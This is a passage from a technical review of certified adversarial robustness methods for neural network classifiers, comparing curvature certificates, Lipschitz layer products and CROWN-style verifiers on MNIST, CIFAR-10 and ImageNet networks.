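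Deeper networks needed a stronger penalty. At γ = 0.01, the three-layer MNIST network reached only 14.21% certified accuracy and the four-layer one 6.25%. The results in the table use γ = 0.05 and 0.07. For four layers, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.07 lowered plain accuracy by 2.2 points, and certified accuracy was still rising at the largest value tried.

At radius 0.5 the differences are smaller. CRT certified 93.35% to 95.5% of MNIST images, while the best rival methods certified 90.45% to 91.38%. Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with randomized smoothing at this radius. In sigmoid networks, CRT was ahead with two layers (95.61% against 93.75%) and slightly behind with four (93.41% against 93.68%). They caution that the smoothing certificates hold only with high probability.

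### Limits of the comparison

The main limitation is again that Singla and Feizi certify only against the runner-up class by default, so the certified accuracy against all nine rivals could be lower. In their appendix, a two-layer sigmoid network trained with CRT had an average certificate over 150 images of 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring class. The runner-up is therefore usually the hardest case, but the averages do not show how many images have a nearer boundary with another class.

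This choice may also favor CRT in the comparison. For randomized smoothing, Singla and Feizi adapted the test so that both methods had to rule out only one rival class. They describe no such change for COAP and CROWN-IBP. If those methods had to rule out all nine, part of CRT's lead comes from an easier test.

Singla and Feizi can understate CRT's certified radius, because they report the distance to the dual problem's minimizing point, which can be smaller than the radius the dual value proves. They compute matrix norms by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below, so a strict proof would need a slightly larger K.

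The certified accuracies seem to be computed on the full test set, which makes the sample size less of a concern. The main text mentions certificates for 150 randomly chosen, correctly classified images, but the appendix links this sample to the average radii and defines certified accuracy as a share of the test samples. A value of 69.79% fits 6,979 of 10,000 test images and cannot be a share of 150.

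All the networks are fully connected, so the results are limited evidence about harder images. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of the comparison with competing methods because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it. In a separate CIFAR-10 test at radius 0.5, the curvature penalty raised certified accuracy from 14.10% to 26.50% with two layers and from zero to 21.07% with four. Accuracy on unperturbed images was only 45% to 50%.

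### Convolutional and residual networks

Entesari and colleagues tested their bound as a penalty on CIFAR-10 with several networks, including convolutional and residual ones. They adjust the penalty's strength during training, raising it when training accuracy is above 60% and lowering it when it is below. They considered putting the closed-form radius itself in the loss, but computing it for every training image can take a lot of computation in large networks.

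They compared the penalty with CRM, a 2023 method by Fazlyab and colleagues that trains on the slope certificate. They also added the penalty to SLL, a design for residual layers with a slope of at most 1. The last three columns give the percent certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
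| Convolutional | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Fully connected | Standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| Residual | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Residual | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

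The penalty raised certified accuracy in all three groups, with the largest gains over CRM at the larger radii. It did not reduce plain accuracy on the fully connected network, but lowered it by almost 19 points on the convolutional network compared with standard training, and by four points on the residual network compared with SLL alone.

The CRM results are much weaker than those in the 2023 paper, where Fazlyab and colleagues used their own network and training and reported 64.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, higher than any result in this table. The experiment therefore supports the curvature penalty on these networks, but does not show that it beats slope-based training at its best.

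### Penalties that do not certify

Other methods reduce curvature but don't provide a certified radius. CURE, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, penalizes an estimate of the loss's curvature at the training images. Singla and Feizi say that CURE and the local linearity regularization of Qin and colleagues (2019) match adversarial training in robustness to attacks. Srinivas and colleagues (2022) used a modified softplus and normalization layers with limited Lipschitz constants. Entesari and colleagues say this caps curvature and improves robustness in experiments.

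As with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, a low estimate at the training points does not limit curvature elsewhere, so it cannot replace K.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks withstood attacks best when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Tanh, at 0.77, is well below this range. If the weights stay fixed, K is proportional to this number, so a smaller value gives a stronger certificate. But weights can change to offset a different activation. For example, a softplus network can represent the same function with a sharper activation if its input weights are smaller and its output weights larger. The best range therefore probably reflects how training behaves more than which functions the network can represent. The paper also measures the loss's curvature with respect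 to the weights, whereas a certificate needs curvature with respect to the input.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects these two kinds of curvature. It draws on findings that a larger learning rate limits how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, and on a theorem that this also limits curvature with respect to the input. A connection is plausible because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so changing either can have the same effect on later layers. The paper applies this to attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, not to certified radii.

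A certificate can be false even if its curvature bound is valid. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a certificate based on how sharply the loss curves with respect to the last layer's weights. The certificate omits the gradient term on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. But at a minimum of the average loss, only the average gradient is zero, so individual examples can still have large gradients. In one case, the formula underestimated the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

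The closed-form certificate would fail in the same way if the gradient were dropped. In the two-unit example, it would become √(2 · 0.3/2.5) ≈ 0.49, which is larger than the true distance of 0.424.

Opazo's other objection concerns training. Adding the same weights to every class's output can make the curvature measure arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Subtracting the average of the classes' weights removes this effect and gives the smallest value of the measure. Singla and Feizi's K avoids the problem because it uses the difference between two classes' output weights. Entesari and colleagues penalize the curvature of all scores together, so their penalty can still change when the predictions do not.

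## How tight the certificates are against verifiers on the same network

A certificate of 0.1 is nearly perfect if the decision boundary lies at distance 0.11 and poor if it lies at distance 1. We therefore judge tightness by comparing each certificate with the true distance r* for the same trained network and input. Computing r* exactly is usually infeasible, so we bound it from below with a stronger verifier and from above with an attack. For example, if a slope certificate is 0.2, a verifier proves robustness up to 0.5 and an attack succeeds at 0.6, the slope certificate is between 33% and 40% of the true distance.

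Perturbations are in the 2-norm throughout, except in the experiments with HiTaB.

### Linear relaxation

The cheapest verifier, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every unit. Take a ReLU version of the two canceling units from earlier, with the margin

g(t) = 1 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(t).

The margin is again 1 everywhere. For t between −R and R, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and R. Interval bounds treat the two outputs as unrelated, so their lower bound on the margin is 1 + 0 − R, which certifies a radius of 1 at t = 0.

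CROWN, a verifier from 2018, encloses each activation between two straight lines instead. If a ReLU's input z lies between lb < 0 and ub > 0, its output is at most ub(z − lb)/(ub − lb) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is (t + R)/2. With the lower line for the unit that raises the margin and the upper line for the unit that reduces it, we get

g(t) ≥ 1 + αt − (t + R)/2.

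At α = ½, the terms in t cancel and the bound is 1 − R/2, which certifies a radius of 2. The layer product is 2 here, so it certifies a radius of only 0.5.

In a deeper network the calculation runs backward from the output:

1. Find a range for the input of every unit, one layer at a time.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each activation with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative.
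3. Substitute the layer's weights and biases, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains.
4. The result is a linear function ⟨w, x⟩ + b that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum is its value at the center minus the radius times the dual norm of w.

The ranges in step 1 come from the same backward calculation, applied to each unit in turn. A 2021 version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the result still holds if the ascent stops early.

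For smooth activations, tangents and chords serve as the two lines. Softplus curves upward everywhere, so any tangent lies below it, and a chord lies above it between the chord's endpoints. In the two-unit softplus example at (0.3, −0.3), using the tangent at the input certifies a radius of 0.285, and choosing the best tangent raises this to 0.338.

| Certificate at (0.3, −0.3) | Original softplus | Ten times sharper |
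|---|---|---|
| Local slope | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| Closed form from curvature | 0.239 | 0.120 |
| Linear relaxation, best tangent | 0.338 | 0.305 |
| Dual value √(2d*) | 0.369 | 0.150 |
| True distance | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The activation function's sharper bend loosens the linear relaxation only slightly, because the gap between a chord and the curve depends mainly on the interval's width and stays finite even for a ReLU.

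### Why Euclidean balls are hard for CROWN

Steps 1 and 2 treat each unit's range separately, so the lines must be valid even when every unit is at the edge of its range at once, which cannot happen in a Euclidean ball. Suppose the input is 0 and the margin is a constant C minus the sum of 100 ReLUs, each applied to a different input feature. Within a ball of radius r, the sum is at most 10r, reached when every feature equals r/10, so the true distance to the decision boundary is C/10.

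CROWN uses only the bounds −r and r on each feature, so its upper line for each ReLU is (x_i + r)/2. The constant parts add up to 50r and the linear parts to at most 5r. The total bound of 55r gives a certificate of C/55, less than a fifth of the true distance. The layer product is tighter here, because the first layer has norm 1 and the output weights have norm 10, which gives a certificate of C/10, equal to the true distance.

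In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "geometric loss" for the error from enclosing a region in a box. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the center as the ball does. They use "functional loss" for the error that arises when the straight-line bounds are not the best possible for the chosen region. α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, so all its error within a layer comes from the box. Bound propagation is stronger for max-norm perturbations because the input region is itself a box.

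### Semidefinite relaxation and SDP-CROWN

A semidefinite relaxation includes products of variables, so it can express that one large feature forces the others to be small. It collects all products x_i x_j in a matrix X, which should equal xxᵀ. That equation is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that X − xxᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The constraint that x lies in a ball of radius r around 0 becomes a linear one: the diagonal entries of X sum to at most r². A ReLU can be encoded in the same way because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and |z| is the nonnegative number whose square is z².

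Such programs give some of the tightest known bounds for the 2-norm, but Chiu and colleagues say they require too much computation to be practical above about ten thousand units. SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and other coauthors introduced in 2025, avoids solving the large program. It carries an ellipsoid through the network alongside the intervals and uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive a formula for linear bounds that need to hold only where the two overlap. The rest of the backward calculation is the same as in α-CROWN.

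The example with 100 ReLUs shows the improvement. The sum of the ReLUs is half the sum of the x_i plus half the sum of the |x_i|. In the ball, the sum of the |x_i| is at most 10r, so the resulting linear upper bound is at most 5r + 5r = 10r, and the certificate is exact. This agrees with a theorem from the 2025 work that the bound is tight whenever the ellipsoid is centered at zero.

A weight matrix usually rotates and stretches an ellipsoid, but SDP-CROWN keeps only ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes. It must therefore enclose the rotated ellipsoid in a larger aligned one, whose size depends on a spectral norm. If the suitably scaled weight matrix has condition number κ, the enclosure is κ times too wide in the ellipsoid's narrowest direction. The two canceling units always have equal inputs, so the true set is a line segment on the diagonal. An aligned ellipse around that segment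 also contains points where the two inputs differ, so the cancellation is lost. SDP-CROWN also takes the slopes of its lines from α-CROWN and optimizes little more than their offsets, which causes functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centered at zero.

The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues addresses both problems. It requires a layer's inputs to equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, and it optimizes the slopes freely. This condition describes the reachable set exactly for the first layer, and in later layers the only error comes from earlier ones.

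The affine image brings back a large eigenvalue condition of the form

σI − D Wᵀ Λ W D has no negative eigenvalues,

where D holds the ellipsoid's semiaxes and Λ a set of multipliers, and a larger σ weakens the bound. SDP-CROWN meets its version of this condition by setting σ to ‖WD‖₂² times the largest multiplier. The new method instead uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which no eigenvalue exceeds the largest row sum of absolute entries. It may rescale the rows and columns first to make those sums smaller. For convolutional layers most entries of WᵀΛW are zero, because two pixels interact only if some filter window covers both. The row sums are then cheap to compute and often not much larger than the eigenvalue.

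### Branch and bound

If the lower bound on the margin is negative, a verifier can split the problem into cases. β-CROWN, from 2021, picks a ReLU whose input z could have either sign and treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. In each case that ReLU is linear and contributes no error. A multiplier β, optimized along with the α values, builds the sign condition into the bound. The verifier discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others further. For the canceling units, one split is enough, because it gives a margin of 1 in both cases at any radius.

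Splitting helps far less when the error is spread over many units. In the example with 100 ReLUs, fixing one lowers the bound only from 55r to about 54.6r. To certify a radius of C/20, half the true distance, every branch needs at least 66 splits, so the search would have to cover more than 2⁶⁶ cases. The layer product certifies the full distance, C/10, with one division.

BICCOS, a 2024 extension, uses results from the search to add further linear constraints, known as cutting planes. Chiu and colleagues use their own bound in the β-CROWN search. They compute its slowest part once, at the start, and reuse it for every case.

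Splitting a ReLU's input range can make each piece exactly linear, but half of a sigmoid is still curved, so branch and bound on a smooth network has to keep narrowing ranges until the bounds are good enough. GenBaB (Shi et al., 2025) extends CROWN-style branch and bound in this way, and Entesari and Fazlyab describe it as bounding smooth activations element by element. In the two-unit softplus example, splitting the second unit's input range at −0.2 replaces one chord with two shorter ones and raises the certificate from 0.338 to about 0.389, above the dual value from curvature.

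### What each method keeps and what it costs

A global constant L has to cover every input and doesn't account for the biases, the activation pattern around the particular image, or the direction in which the margin falls. A curvature certificate also uses the gradient at the image, but its constant K is still one number for the whole network. Verifiers recompute their bounds for each image, which makes them tighter but slower. The times in seconds below are averages per image from experiments by Chiu and colleagues, and each range covers 14 ReLU networks.

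| Method | What it uses at the input | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | Margin | One evaluation once L is known |
| Closed form from curvature | Margin and gradient | One gradient per rival class |
| Curvature dual | Margin and gradient along a search path | Up to 600 gradient steps per rival |
| α-CROWN | Range of each unit, weight signs, biases | 1.4 to 11 s |
| SDP-CROWN | Also a joint limit on each layer | 1.9 to 39 s |
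| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Also how the weights link the units | 1.8 to 25 s |
| The same with branch and bound | Also the signs of split ReLUs | 1.9 to 49 s |
| β-CROWN | Unit ranges and signs of split ReLUs | 38 to 150 s |

β-CROWN had a limit of 150 seconds per image, so its times understate what a complete answer would take. Chiu and colleagues list 0.02 to 1.2 seconds for the layer product, which may include computing the matrix norms. That work need not be repeated, which is why Murray chose global constants for his certifier.

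A slope or curvature certificate gives a radius directly, whereas a complete verifier has to run repeatedly to find one. With the bisection that Brau and colleagues describe, seven runs narrow the range of possible radii to under 1% of its initial width.

Tight certificates also leave less slack for rounding errors. Murray recounts that Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. Some verifiers account for rounding, but a benchmark for one group of them includes no network larger than 170,000 parameters, and those verifiers solve few of its problems.

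### Curvature certificates against CROWN

Singla and Feizi computed their curvature certificate and the CROWN certificate on the same MNIST networks, which have layers of 1,024 sigmoid units. The table gives mean certified radii. The penalty has strength 0.01, and CRT combines it with perturbed training images.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
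| 2 | Curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 | CRT | 0.431 | 1.547 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 | CRT | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |
| 4 | CRT | 0.403 | 1.062 |

The last two rows for three layers agree to five decimal places in both columns, although the two networks differ in certified accuracy by almost seven points, so one row is probably a misprint.

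Both certificates are lower bounds on the same distances, so the larger one limits how tight the smaller one can be. On the ordinary four-layer network, the mean curvature certificate is at most 2.3% of the mean true distance. On the penalized four-layer network, CROWN's mean certificate is at most 39% of the mean true distance. The comparison includes no attack, so the gap between the larger certificate and the true distance is unknown. On similar networks with stronger penalties, though, the dual solution was exact for about 20% to 40% of images.

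Without regularization, going from two layers to four reduces CROWN's mean certificate by about a third and the curvature certificate by a factor of more than 100. The curvature certificate is larger than CROWN's only on the two-layer network, where Singla and Feizi could use their more precise bound for a single hidden layer. Training with the curvature penalty makes it larger on the four-layer network too. The penalty multiplies the four-layer curvature certificate by about 230 and also doubles CROWN's, even though nothing in the training was meant to help CROWN.

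CROWN was two years old at the time of this comparison, and it was weak on Euclidean balls, a problem SDP-CROWN later addressed. α-CROWN had not yet appeared. In the two-unit example, choosing the best tangent raises the result from 0.285 to 0.338, closer to the dual value of 0.369. The factor of 2.6 on the penalized network is a much larger gap to close, but these figures don't show how the curvature certificate compares with current verifiers. The curvature radii may also be too low, since Singla and Feizi report the distance to the minimizing point.

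### The layer product against current verifiers

Chiu and colleagues ran the layer product and six verifiers on the same 14 ReLU networks. Nine of the networks come from the 2025 SDP-CROWN work and were trained with Lipschitz regularization. The tables give verified accuracy in percent, and L stands for the layer product. The last column gives accuracy under a gradient attack.

| Regularized network | L | Radius | Layer product | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branching | Attack |
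|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 0.98 | 1.0 | 29 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 1.14 | 0.3 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 1.21 | 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 0.99 | 24/255 | 39 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 1.53 | 24/255 | 33 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 1.06 | 24/255 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 | 47 |
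| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 1.52 | 24/255 | 33 | 18 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 0.79 | 24/255 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 5.13 | 8/255 | 47.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

The layer product certifies more images than β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks, and takes around a second or less per image, while β-CROWN takes 38 seconds or more. It certifies more images than α-CROWN on all nine, where α-CROWN certifies between 0% and 24.5%. The example with 100 ReLUs suggests that this is because boxes fit Euclidean balls poorly and splitting repairs the error only one unit at a time. Adding the cutting planes of BICCOS changes β-CROWN's results by at most 1.5 points.

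Verifiers that handle the ball properly reverse this result. SDP-CROWN outperforms the layer product on every network, by 2.5 to 16.5 points. It also uses the Lipschitz constants of the layers, since both SDP methods start from balls propagated with those constants on these networks.

On CNN-B, 26.5% of the images survive the attack but have no certificate from the layer product. Branch and bound with affine images proves robustness for at least 25 of those 26.5 percentage points. Across the nine networks, the attack and the best verifier differ by at most 2 points, so almost all of the layer product's gap to the attack column comes from the loose bound rather than from fragile networks.

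The other five networks had no Lipschitz regularization. Going by their names, two had ordinary training (NOR) and three adversarial training (ADV or Adv).

| Unregularized network | L | Radius | Layer product | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branching | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 1,132 | 0.15 | 0 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 514 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
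| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 325 | 8/255 | 0 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 632 | 32/255 | 0 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 446 | 32/255 | 0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The layer product certifies nothing here, because with L = 1,132 and a radius of 0.15, the single-constant formula requires a margin of √2 · 1,132 · 0.15 ≈ 240. Yet at least 86.5% of the images are correctly classified and robust at that radius. SDP-CROWN also becomes much weaker, because the aligned ellipsoids grow too large.

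The best verifier and the attack are within 2 points of each other on the adversarially trained MNIST network but 11 to 14.5 points apart on the other four, which leaves the robustness of more images unresolved. Those images may be robust even though the verifier didn't prove it, or a stronger attack may succeed on some of them.

Chiu and colleagues also removed the new components one at a time and compared lower bounds on the margin over a range of radii, averaged over 20 images and all nine rival classes. The bounds were nearly the same on regularized networks. On unregularized networks, free slopes, affine images and rescaling each tightened the bound, and the improvement over older methods grew with the radius.

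All percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 test images, so a difference of two points would be four images. Chiu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and give no error bars. Verified accuracy counts only the images certified at the chosen radius, so a method that scores zero may still certify images at smaller radii.

### HiTaB in branch and bound

Taylor bounds can also be used inside a branch-and-bound search, where they are judged by how many pieces of the input region the search needs. Entesari and Fazlyab's method, HiTaB, uses the gradient, the Hessian and a limit on how fast the Hessian changes. They tested it on a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The controller is a tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three outputs, trained to imitate a conventional controller that steers around two spherical obstacles. Starting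 from a box of possible states, they bounded the states reachable over ten time steps, or one second.

The baseline was Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, which uses the gradient and a curvature bound recomputed for each piece. The search stops when the gap between the upper and lower bounds reaches the tolerance. Each figure is a mean over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
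| 0.01 | Gradient and local curvature | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient and local curvature | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB needed about an eighth as many pieces and a third of the time. At the stricter one, it needed about a quarter as many pieces, but the 24-second difference in time is smaller than the spread between runs. Each piece took HiTaB roughly three times as long because it has to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue.

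Either of two things could explain why HiTaB's advantage narrowed as the pieces shrank. The closed form bounds the gradient and Hessian terms separately, so its error is quadratic in the size of the piece and shrinks no faster than the baseline's, even though the error term of the Taylor expansion is cubic. HiTaB also computes its constants once for all inputs, whereas the baseline's constants become smaller along with the piece.

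Entesari and Fazlyab did not compare HiTaB with CROWN or GenBaB, and they did not test a classifier. Splitting the input region is practical with six inputs, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

### Does regularization close the gap?

Regularization makes certificates that need little compute competitive on some networks. On the two regularized convolutional MNIST networks, the layer product certifies about 92% of the images that survive the attack. On penalized sigmoid networks, the curvature certificate is far larger than the radius from the 2018 version of CROWN. On CNN-B, however, the layer product certifies only 55% of the surviving images, and a verifier proves nearly all the rest robust.

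A small layer product does not guarantee a small gap between the layer-product certificate and the attack. Five of the regularized networks have layer products between 0.79 and 1.14, but their gaps range from 7 to 21.5 points. Radius and architecture also differ among these networks, so the layer product alone cannot explain the variation.

The gap narrows partly because regularization can lower the attack bound. The regularized MNIST ConvSmall network, which has the same architecture as the two unregularized ones, classifies 87.5% of unperturbed images correctly. That is below the 96.5% accuracy that the best verifier proves for the adversarially trained network at radius 0.25. The regularized network is easier to certify with little compute, but it has fewer correctly classified images to certify.

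A tighter slope bound would recover some of the rest without retraining. Multiplying a ReLU's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the layer product. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, searched for the best such rescaling on an MNIST network of three layers and width 100. The layer product fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works layer by layer, reached 17.88 in almost five minutes, so rescaling achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement.

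Even the better constant enlarges the certified radii by only a factor of 1.5. Kuang and colleagues also note that semidefinite slope bounds ignore the biases and so must assume the worst ones, whereas a verifier uses the actual biases to compute each unit's range. However, the score of zero on unregularized networks applies to the plain layer product. Chiu and colleagues did not test rescaled, pairwise or local constants, any of which would represent slope certificates more fairly.

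How a network was trained biases the comparison. Lipschitz regularization limits the quantity that the layer product depends on, and the curvature penalty is the bound that Singla and Feizi later certify with. Neither was designed to narrow CROWN's relaxation. Training can also favor a verifier, as when Han and Kim's grafting raised α,β-CROWN's verified accuracy while the networks withstood fewer attacks. The comparison is least biased on unregularized networks, where the relaxations are clearly tighter. CROWN, for example, beat the curvature certificate on the ordinary three- and four-layer networks.

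No experiment compares a curvature certificate with a current verifier. Affine-image SDP-CROWN supports only ReLU networks, for which K is infinite, so it can't be run on Singla and Feizi's deep networks, which are all smooth. A direct test would run GenBaB or α-CROWN and an attack on the curvature-penalized sigmoid networks, then count the images left undecided at each radius.

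## Certified accuracy and scale when each method trains its own network

Most published certified accuracies are measured on different networks. Researchers choose an architecture, train it to suit their certificate, and report the share of test images they can certify. A higher score may therefore mean that the certificate is tighter, or that the network is more robust or easier to certify.

The way a network is trained can greatly change how many images a verifier can certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, Alessandro De Palma gave two CIFAR-10 networks the same seven-layer convolutional architecture and ran the same verifier on the first 500 test images, for max-norm perturbations of 2/255. The adversarially trained network was 73.3% accurate under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the images. The other network was trained with a loss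 that included interval bounds. It was 70.7% accurate under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the images.

A more robust network can also score higher with a less precise certificate. At a max-norm radius of 8/255, branch and bound certified 35.5% of CIFAR-10 images for De Palma's network, while SortNet, an earlier network built to have a max-norm slope of at most 1, reached 40.4%. Attacks reduced the accuracy of De Palma's network to 36.8%, so even a perfect certificate could not have raised its score to SortNet's.

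### Networks built with a known slope

Most networks built from layers with a slope of at most 1 use orthogonal weight matrices, which keep the gradient from shrinking. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

Earlier methods usually recomputed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters during training, which was slow. Hu and colleagues start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by exp(A) at each update, where Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal (in two dimensions, it is a rotation), so the product stays orthogonal.

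For small updates, they replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, this multiplies the length of every vector by √(1 + θ⁴/4), an increase of about one part in ten million at θ = 0.03. They replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch because these errors accumulate.

Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

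The certificate is the smallest ratio of margin to slope over all rival classes, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, but with a global slope bound. For each setting, the table compares LipNeXt with the strongest earlier network of this kind that Hu and colleagues list. Radii are Euclidean, and the last two columns are percentages. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

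| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
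| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in every setting, but its networks are much larger. A LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images without generated data, only 0.6 points more than BRONet. Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points on ImageNet at radius 36/255. This holds against BRONet without generated images (37.6%), but the gain is half a point against BRONet with them.

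Extra data had a larger effect than most of the differences between architectures. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

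Without the extra images, a larger network can do worse. Increasing the number of parameters from 64 to 256 million lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In their table, two networks beat LipNeXt at that radius: AOL, an older design, with 49.0%, and SLL, with 47.1%. However, they write that only AOL does.

On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, width helped more than depth. At radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a network four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

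LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues caution that whether its slope bound holds therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

Software mistakes can also inflate certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

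### Networks trained with relaxations

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a ReLU network so that a verifier can later certify it. For each training image, an attack supplies a perturbed image and interval bounds supply a lower limit on each margin. The loss uses a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α) · margin under attack + α · lower bound on the margin.

Training with a small α is close to adversarial training, while a large α favors networks that are easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Another loss term pulls the last hidden layer's outputs towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network with the same architecture. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier runs for up to 600 seconds on each image.

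The table gives accuracy and certified accuracy in percent, for max-norm perturbations. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist | SortNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 67.7 / 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 25.7 / 18.2 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.2 / 14.0 | 14.8 / 9.5 |

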